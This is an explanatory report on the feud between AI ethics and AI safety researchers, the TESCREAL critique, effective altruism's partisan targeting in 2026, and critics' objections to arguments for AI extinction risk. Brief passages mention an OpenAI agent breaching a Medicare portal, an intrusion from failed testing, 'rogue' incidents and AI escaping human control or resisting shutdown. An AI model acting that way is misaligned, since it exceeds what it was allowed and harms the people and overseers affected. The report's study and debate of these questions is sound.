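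Media attention to extinction has grown. Fortune (2026) compares Jacob Coxon's resignation thread, which drew more than 100 million views, to two similar posts. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours. These figures don't show what those readers would otherwise have read about. For some it may have been facial recognition, but for others it was probably something unrelated to AI, such as football.

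Politicians have also taken up the risk of extinction. The British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. After Coxon resigned, The Next Web reported on a bill called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until safety rules were in place. Neither example shows that legislators dropped a bill on surveillance or biased hiring to make room for work on extinction. Some politicians have sided with the critics, including Britain's House of Lords, which called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

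The clearest conflict over law is that a rule against one danger could make another worse, however much time legislators have. Richards and colleagues point out that limits on releasing open-source models make sense if the goal is to prevent an AI from escaping human control, but the same limits could make AI companies less transparent and strengthen monopolies.

### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru and Torres also argue that the people who warn about superintelligence and the people racing to build it belong to the same movement. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping sets of ideas:

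- transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves radically
- extropianism, the first organized transhumanist movement, which emerged around 1990
- singularitarianism, which expects AI to improve itself until it far exceeds humans
- cosmism, which adds the hope of colonizing space and re-engineering the universe
- rationalism, the effort to reason as well as possible, in the sense used on the forum LessWrong
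- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that people should give great moral weight to the far future

Torres, a former longtermist, told Truthdig's audience that AI "doomers" want much the same high-tech utopia as accelerationists, who want to build AI as fast as possible. Doomers think AGI is likely to kill everyone, while accelerationists think that unlikely. This helps explain why Gebru doesn't treat people who call for a pause as natural allies.

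The claim about eugenics depends on the history of transhumanism. Torres describes two waves of eugenics. The first tried to change the population by influencing who had children, and the second, which began with genetic engineering in the 1970s, hoped to alter people directly. According to Torres, first-wave eugenicists developed transhumanism when they asked why they should stop at improving humanity if they could create a superior species to follow it. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarizes a paper in which Gebru and Torres argue that eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the movement uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

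The history helps explain why people set out to build AGI. Nick Bostrom, for example, took part in the extropian movement in the 1990s and later helped to found longtermism. But an idea's origin doesn't show whether it is true. A person can reject all seven sets of ideas and still believe that AI might escape human control. Häggström advises his own side to rely less on longtermism in public debate, because people who fear that AI could kill them within years don't need an argument about future generations.

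In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan asks whether the label is informative. It is no guide to what someone wants done about AI, since it covers both Yudkowsky, who would ban superintelligence, and people who want to build it quickly.

Häggström also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Geoffrey Hinton unfairly. Hinton said he considered superintelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that those harms were already happening and needed urgent action. According to Häggström, Gebru and Torres left out the second part, in which Hinton agreed with them. Yet Häggström finds some support for their suspicions, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement on extinction and kept racing to develop AI.

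The critique mixes hostility with disagreement. Torres attacks Bostrom's character by calling him a "neo-eugenicist". But Gebru and Torres also make an argument that anyone can assess. They write in their paper's abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, that engineers can test a system built for a specific task, but nobody can properly test something as undefined as AGI for safety. Many existential-risk researchers would agree, and would give this as a reason not to build AGI yet.

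### How the safety side replies

Häggström expected researchers in AI ethics and AI safety to be telling each other to be quiet, but he found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. When people in AI safety complained to him, they usually complained about being told to stop talking, and almost never about the work that ethics researchers do.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) provide some support for this in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They used an AI model to judge how 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers treated the other field, and checked 272 of its decisions themselves. They classed 1.48 percent of the ethics papers (26) as "radical confrontation", meaning an effort to discredit the other side, compared with 0.34 percent of the safety papers (6). The rate was about four times as high among ethics papers, but both counts are small. Researchers who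 feel their field is losing the competition for attention also have more reason to complain.

Häggström's main reply is that the word "distraction" assumes the danger isn't real. Meredith Whittaker, another critic from AI ethics, has called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, money spent on it is wasted, even if none of it is taken from AI ethics. But a real danger would deserve attention even if other problems got less as a result. The critics therefore can't avoid the question of whether AI could end humanity, and Häggström complains that they rarely engage with it.

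His speculation about why is less convincing. He suggests, among other things, that people who see every issue as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everybody. He admits that this is the most speculative part of his essay. A simpler explanation is that researchers who study documented harms want the same kind of evidence for future ones.

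Another reply is that AI safety covers much more than extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers for *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) and sorted the risks they addressed into eight types. The most common was "noise and outliers", which covers problems such as a classifier making mistakes on messy data. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which included the few papers on malevolent or superintelligent AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worry that equating safety with extinction drives away researchers who doubt predictions of extinction, and creates resistance to safety measures that would be useful anyway.

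Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's review shows that a lot of safety research concerns present systems, but its method favored that result. They searched for papers about AI that used words such as "safe" or "robust", which also returned much ordinary engineering. They left out LessWrong and most papers without peer review, where existential-risk researchers often publish, and their search ended in November 2023. The review also doesn't answer Bender and Gebru, whose criticism isn't about work on more reliable classifiers.

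### Attempts to work together

AI ethics and AI safety researchers ignore each other's work far more often than they attack it. In a 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 95.4 percent of papers didn't engage with the other field in any depth. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never mentioned it.

Roytburg and Miller found a similar separation in collaborations, 83.1 percent of which link authors from the same field. They also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between the two. But the figure was still 86.4 percent when they shuffled the field labels at random, so most of this dependence comes from the overall structure of the network.

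Some researchers have tried to show that the two sets of concerns overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms AI does now can make other existential risks worse. For instance, AI-generated misinformation could make it harder for governments to contain a pandemic. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed only 59 of the papers they reviewed as real attempts to bring the fields together. Many of these applied a safety method, such as training a model on human preferences, to an ethical question, such as whose preferences should count.

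The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now exists for this purpose. Roytburg and Miller welcome it but point out that even its call for papers puts safety and ethics in separate tracks.

Cooperation in politics has had mixed results. The Pro-Human AI Declaration brought the Future of Life Institute together with teachers' and actors' unions. But Bender has criticized Senator Bernie Sanders, who seemed a likely ally for both sides because he distrusts technology companies as much as she does. When he wrote about AI's existential dangers in December 2025, Bender, Alex Hanna and Decca Muldowney published a response in their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, titled "Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom". Sanders later hosted a panel on the subject with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Bender and Hanna (2026) devoted a podcast episode,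 *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, to what they called his "descent into doomerism".

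## Why has effective altruism become a target, and how did the dispute turn partisan?

Effective altruism (EA) became known partly for fighting malaria. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres attack it from the left, as one of seven ideologies they group under the acronym TESCREAL. In September 2026 the Trump administration began attacking it from the right. A Pentagon account on X posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

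EA makes a useful target because its donors have paid for much of AI safety and its members do much of the work. The crimes of its most famous donor had also given it a poor reputation before the administration took an interest.

### From malaria to AI

The movement grew out of a 1972 argument by the philosopher Peter Singer. If you would ruin your clothes to save a drowning child, he reasoned, you should also give up some comforts to save a child abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* describes how others turned this argument into a method. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance to start GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do with their money. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate at least 10 percent of their income.

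Effective altruists look for problems that are large, solvable and neglected, as Yáñez-Richards explained for the news agency EFE. In the 2010s extinction from AI seemed to qualify, because the stakes were enormous and hardly anyone was working on it. Even a tiny reduction in that risk can look like a better use of money than other charity. Singer's *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* ("Trump's mistaken war on effective altruism") cites GiveWell's estimate that $2.6 billion in donations will save more than 340,000 lives. That is about $7,600 per life. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. By this reckoning, a project that achieved it for less than about $60 million would save lives at a lower cost than GiveWell's charities, even before counting future generations.

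The one-in-a-million figure is the problem, because nobody can measure how far a grant has lowered the risk of extinction. Researchers can test mosquito nets by comparing malaria deaths in villages with and without them. A movement that became known for demanding evidence now makes large grants based on guesses. The grants may still be sensible, since ignoring a risk because it is hard to measure would also be a guess. But the reliance on guesses helps explain how someone can admire GiveWell and distrust EA's work on AI.

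The main funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which draws on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Scribner reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026) that it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy also paid the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in federal departments and congressional committees. Many effective altruists took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could do both great good and great harm, as Forlini reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026).

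People who feared advanced AI helped to build the companies now racing to create it. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* argued that the AI safety movement had achieved the exact opposite of its goals by sparking an arms race. OpenAI might have found funding elsewhere, but the complaint is uncomfortable because the commenter shares the worry about AI.

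### FTX and the OpenAI board

Sam Bankman-Fried said he went into finance to make a fortune he could give away, and for a few years he was the public face of EA. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison for a fraud that cost customers billions of dollars. Time magazine reported in 2023 that colleagues had warned several EA leaders about his conduct years before the collapse, so the movement couldn't simply say that he had fooled everyone.

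Some critics think the FTX fraud followed from EA's philosophy. If only results matter, a person might justify stealing money because he expects it to do more good elsewhere. MacAskill condemned the fraud and noted that he had rejected this reasoning in print. The worry is still reasonable, because a movement that teaches people to calculate the good they do can't control what they include in the calculation. But it concerns EA's ethics and has no bearing on whether an advanced AI would resist shutdown.

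A year after FTX collapsed, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Two of the four directors who voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. The board said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Many people in Silicon Valley concluded that effective altruists had tried to wreck a successful company because they feared its technology.

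That account is probably wrong. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly misled the board, and a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI blamed a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. But the directors explained themselves so badly that the public had few alternatives to the story of a doomsday coup. The EA Forum commenter counted the "terribly executed attempt to oust Altman" among the safety movement's mistakes.

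*DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico article from December 2023, had already described a "small army" of effective altruists in Washington and reported that some observers thought the movement had become a cult obsessed with an AI doomsday. The movement is insular. In a 2024 survey of its members that Forlini cites, 68.8 percent were men, 75 percent were white, 70 percent leaned left, and the average age was 32. Its leading figures also have close personal ties. Karnofsky, for example, once shared a home with Dario Amodei, is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, and now works at Anthropic, which the siblings helped found.

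People in such a small circle can easily mistake agreement for evidence. But "cult" usually implies a leader whom members must obey. EA has no leader or official spokesperson, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), and its members criticize it constantly on its own forum. Some accounts of the Bay Area's EA and rationalist circles include allegations of sexual harassment. Those allegations are serious whether or not the movement is a cult, but they can't apply to everyone who gives a tenth of their salary to charity.

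### Airstrikes and real attacks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who belongs to the neighboring rationalist movement, gave opponents of effective altruism their most quotable line in a March 2023 article for Time. He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large AI training runs, and wrote that if a country that had not joined the ban built a computing cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such runs.

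Some of the White House press corps laughed when a Fox News correspondent asked President Biden's press secretary about the article, according to City Journal's *Should we pause AI*. The magazine's writer, an AI optimist, did not find it funny and feared that such dire warnings might halt a technology with immense potential.

Yudkowsky later explained that he meant states enforcing an international agreement as a last resort. He was not calling for private violence or a nuclear first strike. Critics who say he wants to bomb data centers usually leave out the agreement. That omission matters because governments have used force against weapons programs before, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Still, few arms-control advocates would risk nuclear war to stop someone from training a computer program. The proposal makes sense only to someone nearly certain that the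 alternative is extinction, so readers who doubted that had good reason to be alarmed.

In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old who they said had written about AI causing human extinction. PauseAI condemned the attack.

Critics of EA also often bring up the Zizians, whom Mother Jones calls an extremely violent group with "some effective altruist DNA". Prosecutors have charged people connected to the group over several killings, including that of a US Border Patrol agent in January 2025. The group had broken with the rationalist community years earlier and protested against it. Its known victims were not AI developers, so these killings are poor evidence of what fear of AI leads people to do.

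Extremism researcher Jordyn Abrams believes the "increasingly dangerous narrative" around AI has contributed to violence. In *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti-tech violence*, Abrams asks AI leaders to be open about the risks but avoid doomerism. Careful wording would help, but a researcher who sincerely puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent can't make that sound calm without misleading people. The advice could also silence true warnings along with false ones.

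### How the parties took sides

The fight over EA began inside the technology industry. In October 2023 Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Under the heading "The Enemy" he listed existential risk alongside tech ethics and sustainability, which put Yudkowsky and Gebru, who usually disagree, on the same side. He also wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that letting people die for lack of AI was "a form of murder". The argument has merit, because delay could postpone new medicines, but calling opponents murderers is still hostile.

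The dispute did not yet follow party lines when California debated SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and to be able to shut them down. Scott Wiener, a Democrat, wrote it, and its sponsors included Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and so did Nancy Pelosi, a fellow Democrat. Elon Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it.

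Donald Trump's return to office brought the industry's side of the argument into government. Vice President JD Vance warned in early 2025 that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, coined the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a network of EA billionaires.

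Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium. According to Briefly's *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, which quotes the Fortune article, she traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The funding is concentrated, but that can't explain most of the public's distrust, since most complaints about AI have little to do with extinction.

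Other conservatives linked EA to foreign enemies. Erwin, in *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*, compared EA supporters to the hippies who wanted to disarm during the Cold War. This treats a disagreement about strategy as one about loyalty, because people might want to slow AI if they think losing control of it would be worse for Americans than losing a race. Many who hold this view also want China to slow down.

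Even so, the administration's position shifted during 2026. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that in May the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. Anthropic's Mythos, which could find security flaws with extraordinary speed, had alarmed officials. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reported that more than 60 Trump allies, including Steve Bannon, urged the president that same month to test and approve such models before release. By September, Trump was calling the danger a hoax.

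### September 2026

Trump spoke to an industry conference through Jensen Huang's phone on September 14, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown. He promised that the robots would not take over and said "The whole thing is a hoax". On Truth Social he compared the warnings to earlier ones about climate change and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He called the people behind the warnings revolutionaries for "a Bad and Evil Cause" and hinted, without giving evidence, that they worked for somebody hostile to the United States.

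The Trump administration argues that slowing down would let China get ahead, but its officials mostly attacked EA instead. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes how they cast effective altruists as the enemy. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told Fox News that there was "no doubt this is a coordinated campaign to scare people". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused EA of trying to "strong arm" the military with sanctimonious rhetoric, a complaint that has little to do with extinction. Forlini suggests that opponents of regulation used culture-war language to discredit public anxiety before it could lead to laws.

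The memo that attracted the most attention circulated in the White House, but its author was a Trump political adviser who doesn't work there, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained it and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. AFP's later description of it as "a White House memo" is therefore imprecise. The adviser claimed that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for the welfare of farmed shrimp. A section titled "The Anthropic knot" described the Amodeis' ties to the movement. The adviser also mentioned Bankman-Fried, and brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds without connecting any of them directly to Amodei.

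The memo was a political document, written for a president whose staff had already advised against a meeting because "Dario's a little too weird". It only had to make the people who gave the warnings seem alien, not show that the warnings were false.

The New York Post did much the same for its readers. Mother Jones reported that the Post called effective altruists a "group of woke elitists" who believe in open borders. A second story was about Nate Soares's romantic relationship with a woman who writes about sex. The Post barely discussed his work. His private life has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, and publishing it as a reason to distrust him is plainly hostile.

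### Sankar's Leninists

The most substantial attack came from Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the military. His Free Press essay, *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026), called the "EA doomsayers" the "Leninist vanguard of the algorithmic age". Lenin believed that a small group of revolutionaries understood the future and could force everyone else to comply. Sankar thinks effective altruists make the same claim when they use probabilities to justify restricting a technology he believes everyone should have. According to The Free Press Journal, he also cited Bankman-Fried as an example of how EA's language can hide self-interest.

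Sankar is right that if only a few people can judge whether an AI model is safe, those people will have great power without being elected. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* makes a similar case while granting that most of these people are sincere. But Lenin's party seized power, whereas effective altruists mostly lobby elected officials, who can refuse them, as Newsom's veto showed. The comparison fits Yudkowsky even less well, because he wants nobody, including his friends, to have superintelligence.

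Sankar's account of his opponents has also changed. In an earlier interview he called doomerism a "fund-raising shtick" that let AI companies boast of their power, according to Gizmodo's *Palantir CTO Thinks AI-Driven Mass Unemployment Is a ‘Fundraising Shtick’*. That charge of salesmanship differs from his later charge of Leninism, though both could apply to people at the same company. Despite his objections to the ideology, he said in November that Palantir still worked with Anthropic and that he didn't regret it, as Constantin reported in *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* (2026).

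His own chief executive, Alex Karp, disagreed with Amodei without any of this. Karp said he would strongly favor a complete pause if the United States had no adversaries, but that it does have them, according to *Le trame dei dem per la Casa Bianca dietro lo scontro Palantir-Anthropic*, an article in the Italian newspaper La Verità. People can debate that argument, for instance by asking whether the United States and China could each check that the other had stopped.

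### How EA and Anthropic replied

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that EA's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them, and that the movement could explain itself better. He accepted that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but said "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", since global health and development has for years received much more money. This funding split answers the claim that EA is only a doomsday lobby, but not the worry about its influence, because a modest sum can dominate a small field like AI safety. Robinson himself has served as a trustee of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board.

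Anthropic's leaders have tried to distance themselves from effective altruism (EA). Dario Amodei says he isn't a member. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps shape Claude's character, said EA was not a theme of the organization. They may well be telling the truth about how they see themselves, but critics point to marriages, investments and early staff, and a person can have such ties without using the label. Anthropic would have a better answer if it said plainly how EA had influenced it and why that did or didn't matter.

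Singer at first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire. He asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could oppose effectiveness, and cited the number of lives that EA's donors expect to save. This is a good reply to people who call the movement evil, but neither those lives nor the FTX scandal is evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

### Was it a coordinated campaign?

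Michael's charge of coordination got its most detailed treatment in late October, when The Stanford Review, a student publication, announced evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown. It set out a sequence of events:

- OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on July 21.
- A week later, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, with organizational help from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode.
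- METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation of the intrusion on August 26.
- Jacob Coxon resigned on September 8, and Amodei's essay followed four days later.

At each step the Review found people with connections to EA.

Many of the connections are real. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money, recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025 and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, according to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, and Encode's general counsel were among the first three people to share Coxon's thread, all within 15 minutes. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared, so he must have spoken to the newspaper before posting it.

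Other parts of the investigation are wrong or misleading. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for help building the tools to slow AI down later, but the Review wrote that it called on the government to slow AI down. The Review described Tallinn as the leader of the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded but Max Tegmark leads. It linked Guidelight's Page Hedley to FTX through Longview Philanthropy, where he worked from 2024 to 2025, but FTX's charitable fund had closed in 2022. It introduced his colleague Steven Adler as a former employee of an institute that promotes technological progress, but left out his safety work at OpenAI, which seems a more likely reason for his interest in the subject. It also reported whom one researcher used to date, and repeatedly treated an EA Forum account as proof of belonging to a network, though anyone can open one.

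The word "premeditated" is the biggest problem with the Review's accusation. The sequence began with a failure in OpenAI's own testing, which no nonprofit could have planned. Groups that had wanted slower AI for years used that failure, much as gun-control groups campaign after a shooting. The Review cited no message or meeting showing that anyone had planned these events, and it published no reply from the people it accused. It did not dispute what METR and Redwood had found, and it conceded that the slowdown proposals could reduce existential risk before questioning the network's "ultimate motives".

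There is better evidence that Coxon's publicity was planned. The news site Pirate Wires obtained an email in which a communications firm, DEY., tried to book an interview for him the day after his thread. Two people told the site that the firm was working with him. That same day, Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out". He answered "Not at all". RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) reports that he told the Washington Post he had not worked with any organization to promote the announcement before posting it, though he admitted gathering about ten people in a group chat to spread it.

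If Pirate Wires' sources are right, Coxon's answer to Baier was at best misleading, and it is fair to trust him a little less on such matters. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports his explanation that he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, which is compatible with everything in the email. People who expect attention often seek help with it, and getting help with publicity is much less serious than plotting to engineer a resignation. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that Pirate Wires did not show that Coxon had invented his warning.

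### What shared money can show

*Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox 2026, Blaze Media) moves from Anthropic to Bankman-Fried in a single sentence and to polyamory in the next paragraph. Bankman-Fried did invest in Anthropic, but he also invested in many companies that have nothing to do with AI, and nobody thinks less of their products for it.

Links of this kind are easy to find in a small field. Josh Engels left DeepMind's safety team for METR because he doubted that current AI systems were aligned enough to improve themselves safely. A chart would show his move as another link between organizations, but someone with his worry and skills had few other places to go. Such charts can also mislead by linking people who disagree. DEY.'s clients include both Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, who hold sharply opposed views on AI.

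Amuse on X finds it suspicious that Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic and funded groups that spread Coxon's thread. But the thread appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and it accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Promoting it would probably have hurt his investment, unless he expected Anthropic to gain more from regulation than it lost in reputation. The newsletter concedes that no document shows him directing a post.

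Shared funding matters when people count endorsements. If ten organizations rely on the same two donors and all say that AI is dangerous, they provide much less than ten independent opinions. The donors can choose groups that already agree with them, without telling anyone what to say. The people in AI safety who advised Coxon also quickly spread his warning, and some of them worked for nonprofits whose funders have ties to EA, according to the Hindustan Times. Their support shouldn't count as independent confirmation of what he said.

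It matters even more for evaluators. If METR gets the access to AI companies that Amodei has proposed, the public will have to rely on its judgment. METR's critics are right to ask who pays it and who its staff are friends with. The obvious remedy is several evaluators with different funders, including some who doubt the case for existential risk. The same standard should apply to the other side, including the network of super PACs that AI investors finance.

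### Critics on the left, advocates on the right

Bannon is hard to fit into the administration's story because he is neither left-wing nor an effective altruist. Some opponents say that conservatives like him give the movement political cover. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* quotes a claim that the movement hires "enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship". Staff from the Center for AI Safety did help to start Humans First, the conservative group behind the May letter, so its origins deserve a mention whenever it presents itself as grassroots. But if every Republican who worries about AI counts as hired cover, no Republican support could count as sincere.

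Progressive politicians have embraced the warnings more openly. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, published by Common Dreams, reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona and Bernie Sanders want Congress to ban superintelligence. Yet some of the sharpest ridicule of EA comes from outside Trump's camp. *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) imagines drone safety in the hands of bloggers who fear that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly the drones into people. Greenwood wants regulation, but by experienced engineers who study realistic accidents. A Democratic donor with a stake in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy". Trump's chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a commissioner from the Biden years have both raised the concern that Amodei's slowdown would create a cartel.

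In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) saw an opportunity in the Democratic victories of November 2026, announced plans for an anti-TESCREAL institute, and hoped to reach the young progressives entering Congress. Sanders and Ansari will be asking some of those progressives to vote for a ban.

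## How do critics answer the claim that AI will surpass human abilities?

The first premise of the argument for existential risk is that AI will surpass human abilities, and the second is that such abilities would bring decisive power. Some critics address these premises directly. Many more mix an objection to one of them with other complaints, such as those about the donors and scandals of effective altruism, which aren't evidence about AI's future abilities. Readers have to separate out these complaints before they can judge the objection.

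### Four kinds of criticism

Critics of the warnings may object to the people who give them, their priorities, their evidence, or a premise of their argument.

*What If We Could Have A Future?*, published by the sports and culture site Defector after Jacob Coxon's resignation, mostly criticizes the people who discuss all-powerful AI. It calls these rationalists and effective altruists "the most exhausting humans who ever lived". It also promises readers that "Autocorrect will not be exterminating humanity". That sounds like an objection to the claim that AI will surpass human abilities, but Coxon had already said that current models can't exterminate humanity.

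An objection about priorities can be right even if superintelligence is coming. Korman (2026), a security engineer, argued in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal showed the real danger to be mundane, and that AI companies' fixation on a "machine god" was making it worse. This is a version of the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harm.

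The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) points out that experts have reached no consensus that extinction is likely, and it blames the recent "rogue" incidents on poor oversight and engineering flaws that ordinary security practices could fix. These are reasons to be less confident in the warnings, but not to think that AI will stay below human ability. Experts have also reached no consensus that extinction is unlikely.

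A single article can contain several kinds of objection. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* calls the argument vague (evidence), says that no AI yet outdoes most people at most tasks (a premise, though only about today's AI), and notes that AI companies benefit from hype before they sell shares (the people). Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, also combined objections in a comment that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduced. He said that the people who worry about AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. The habit was stacking one dubious assumption on another. That is a serious objection, because every added assumption lowers the probability of the conclusion, but the remark about membership does not strengthen it.

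In a 2023 survey of skepticism, Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean instead sort objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion", which label each objection a mistake before describing it. Their catalog is still useful, and some of its replies are good. For example, some people compare worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The survey quotes the reply that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe.

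Other replies are weaker. Some skeptics argue that a catastrophe requires many things to happen in sequence, so a failure at any step would prevent it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call this incorrect because AI is already harmful. But the skeptics were talking about extinction, and present harm doesn't make any of the later steps more likely.

### Sorting the reviews of one book

Adam Becker's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, appeared in The Atlantic under the title *The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying* (2025). The title is about Yudkowsky and Soares themselves, whatever the merits of the review's arguments.

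In *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk, thought that the book's conclusion depended on AI improving very suddenly, and that the book contained hardly any argument for this. In her view, if AI improves gradually, people could practice on weaker systems and learn from their failures. William MacAskill raised much the same objection, along with others about the AI's goals.

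The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* grants that a superintelligence could probably kill us, and calls this the strongest point of the book it reviews. The reviewer objects that the book leaves later assumptions unstated and undefended. One is that the warning signs have already appeared, so any plan worth carrying out is worth starting now. The reviewer also wishes the book had a better editor, a criticism of the prose that fits none of the four kinds.

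Of the four reviewers, only Collier, MacAskill and The Argument's reviewer named the premise they doubted, and all three take the danger from AI seriously. Four reviews are too few to establish a pattern, but people who already care about a conclusion have more reason to examine the argument for it closely.

### Pinker, Alexander and the duel

The most prominent argument over these premises in the autumn of 2026 began on September 20, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. He wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous".

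In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined a formal debate because he thought such debates reward zingers. He also thought people should bet on predictions they can check rather than on how an audience will vote. He expressed immense admiration for Alexander and apologized for any inadvertent offense, but he stood by "preposterous" as a description of most doom scenarios, writing that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

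Alexander had accused Pinker of saying, or boosting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that they deserve to be laughed out of the room. Pinker replied that he had never criticized Alexander publicly or called him names. Both could be telling the truth, because Alexander was complaining about remarks on a whole group, some of them made by other people, rather than about insults to him personally.

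Alexander answered with an open letter of his own. He agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth and said he had not proposed one for that purpose. He joked that he had done so because California law forbids challenging anybody to a duel, but he also accused Pinker of "dishonorable" public writing on AI. He promised to answer Pinker's four arguments first and then "move on to directly impugning your honor".

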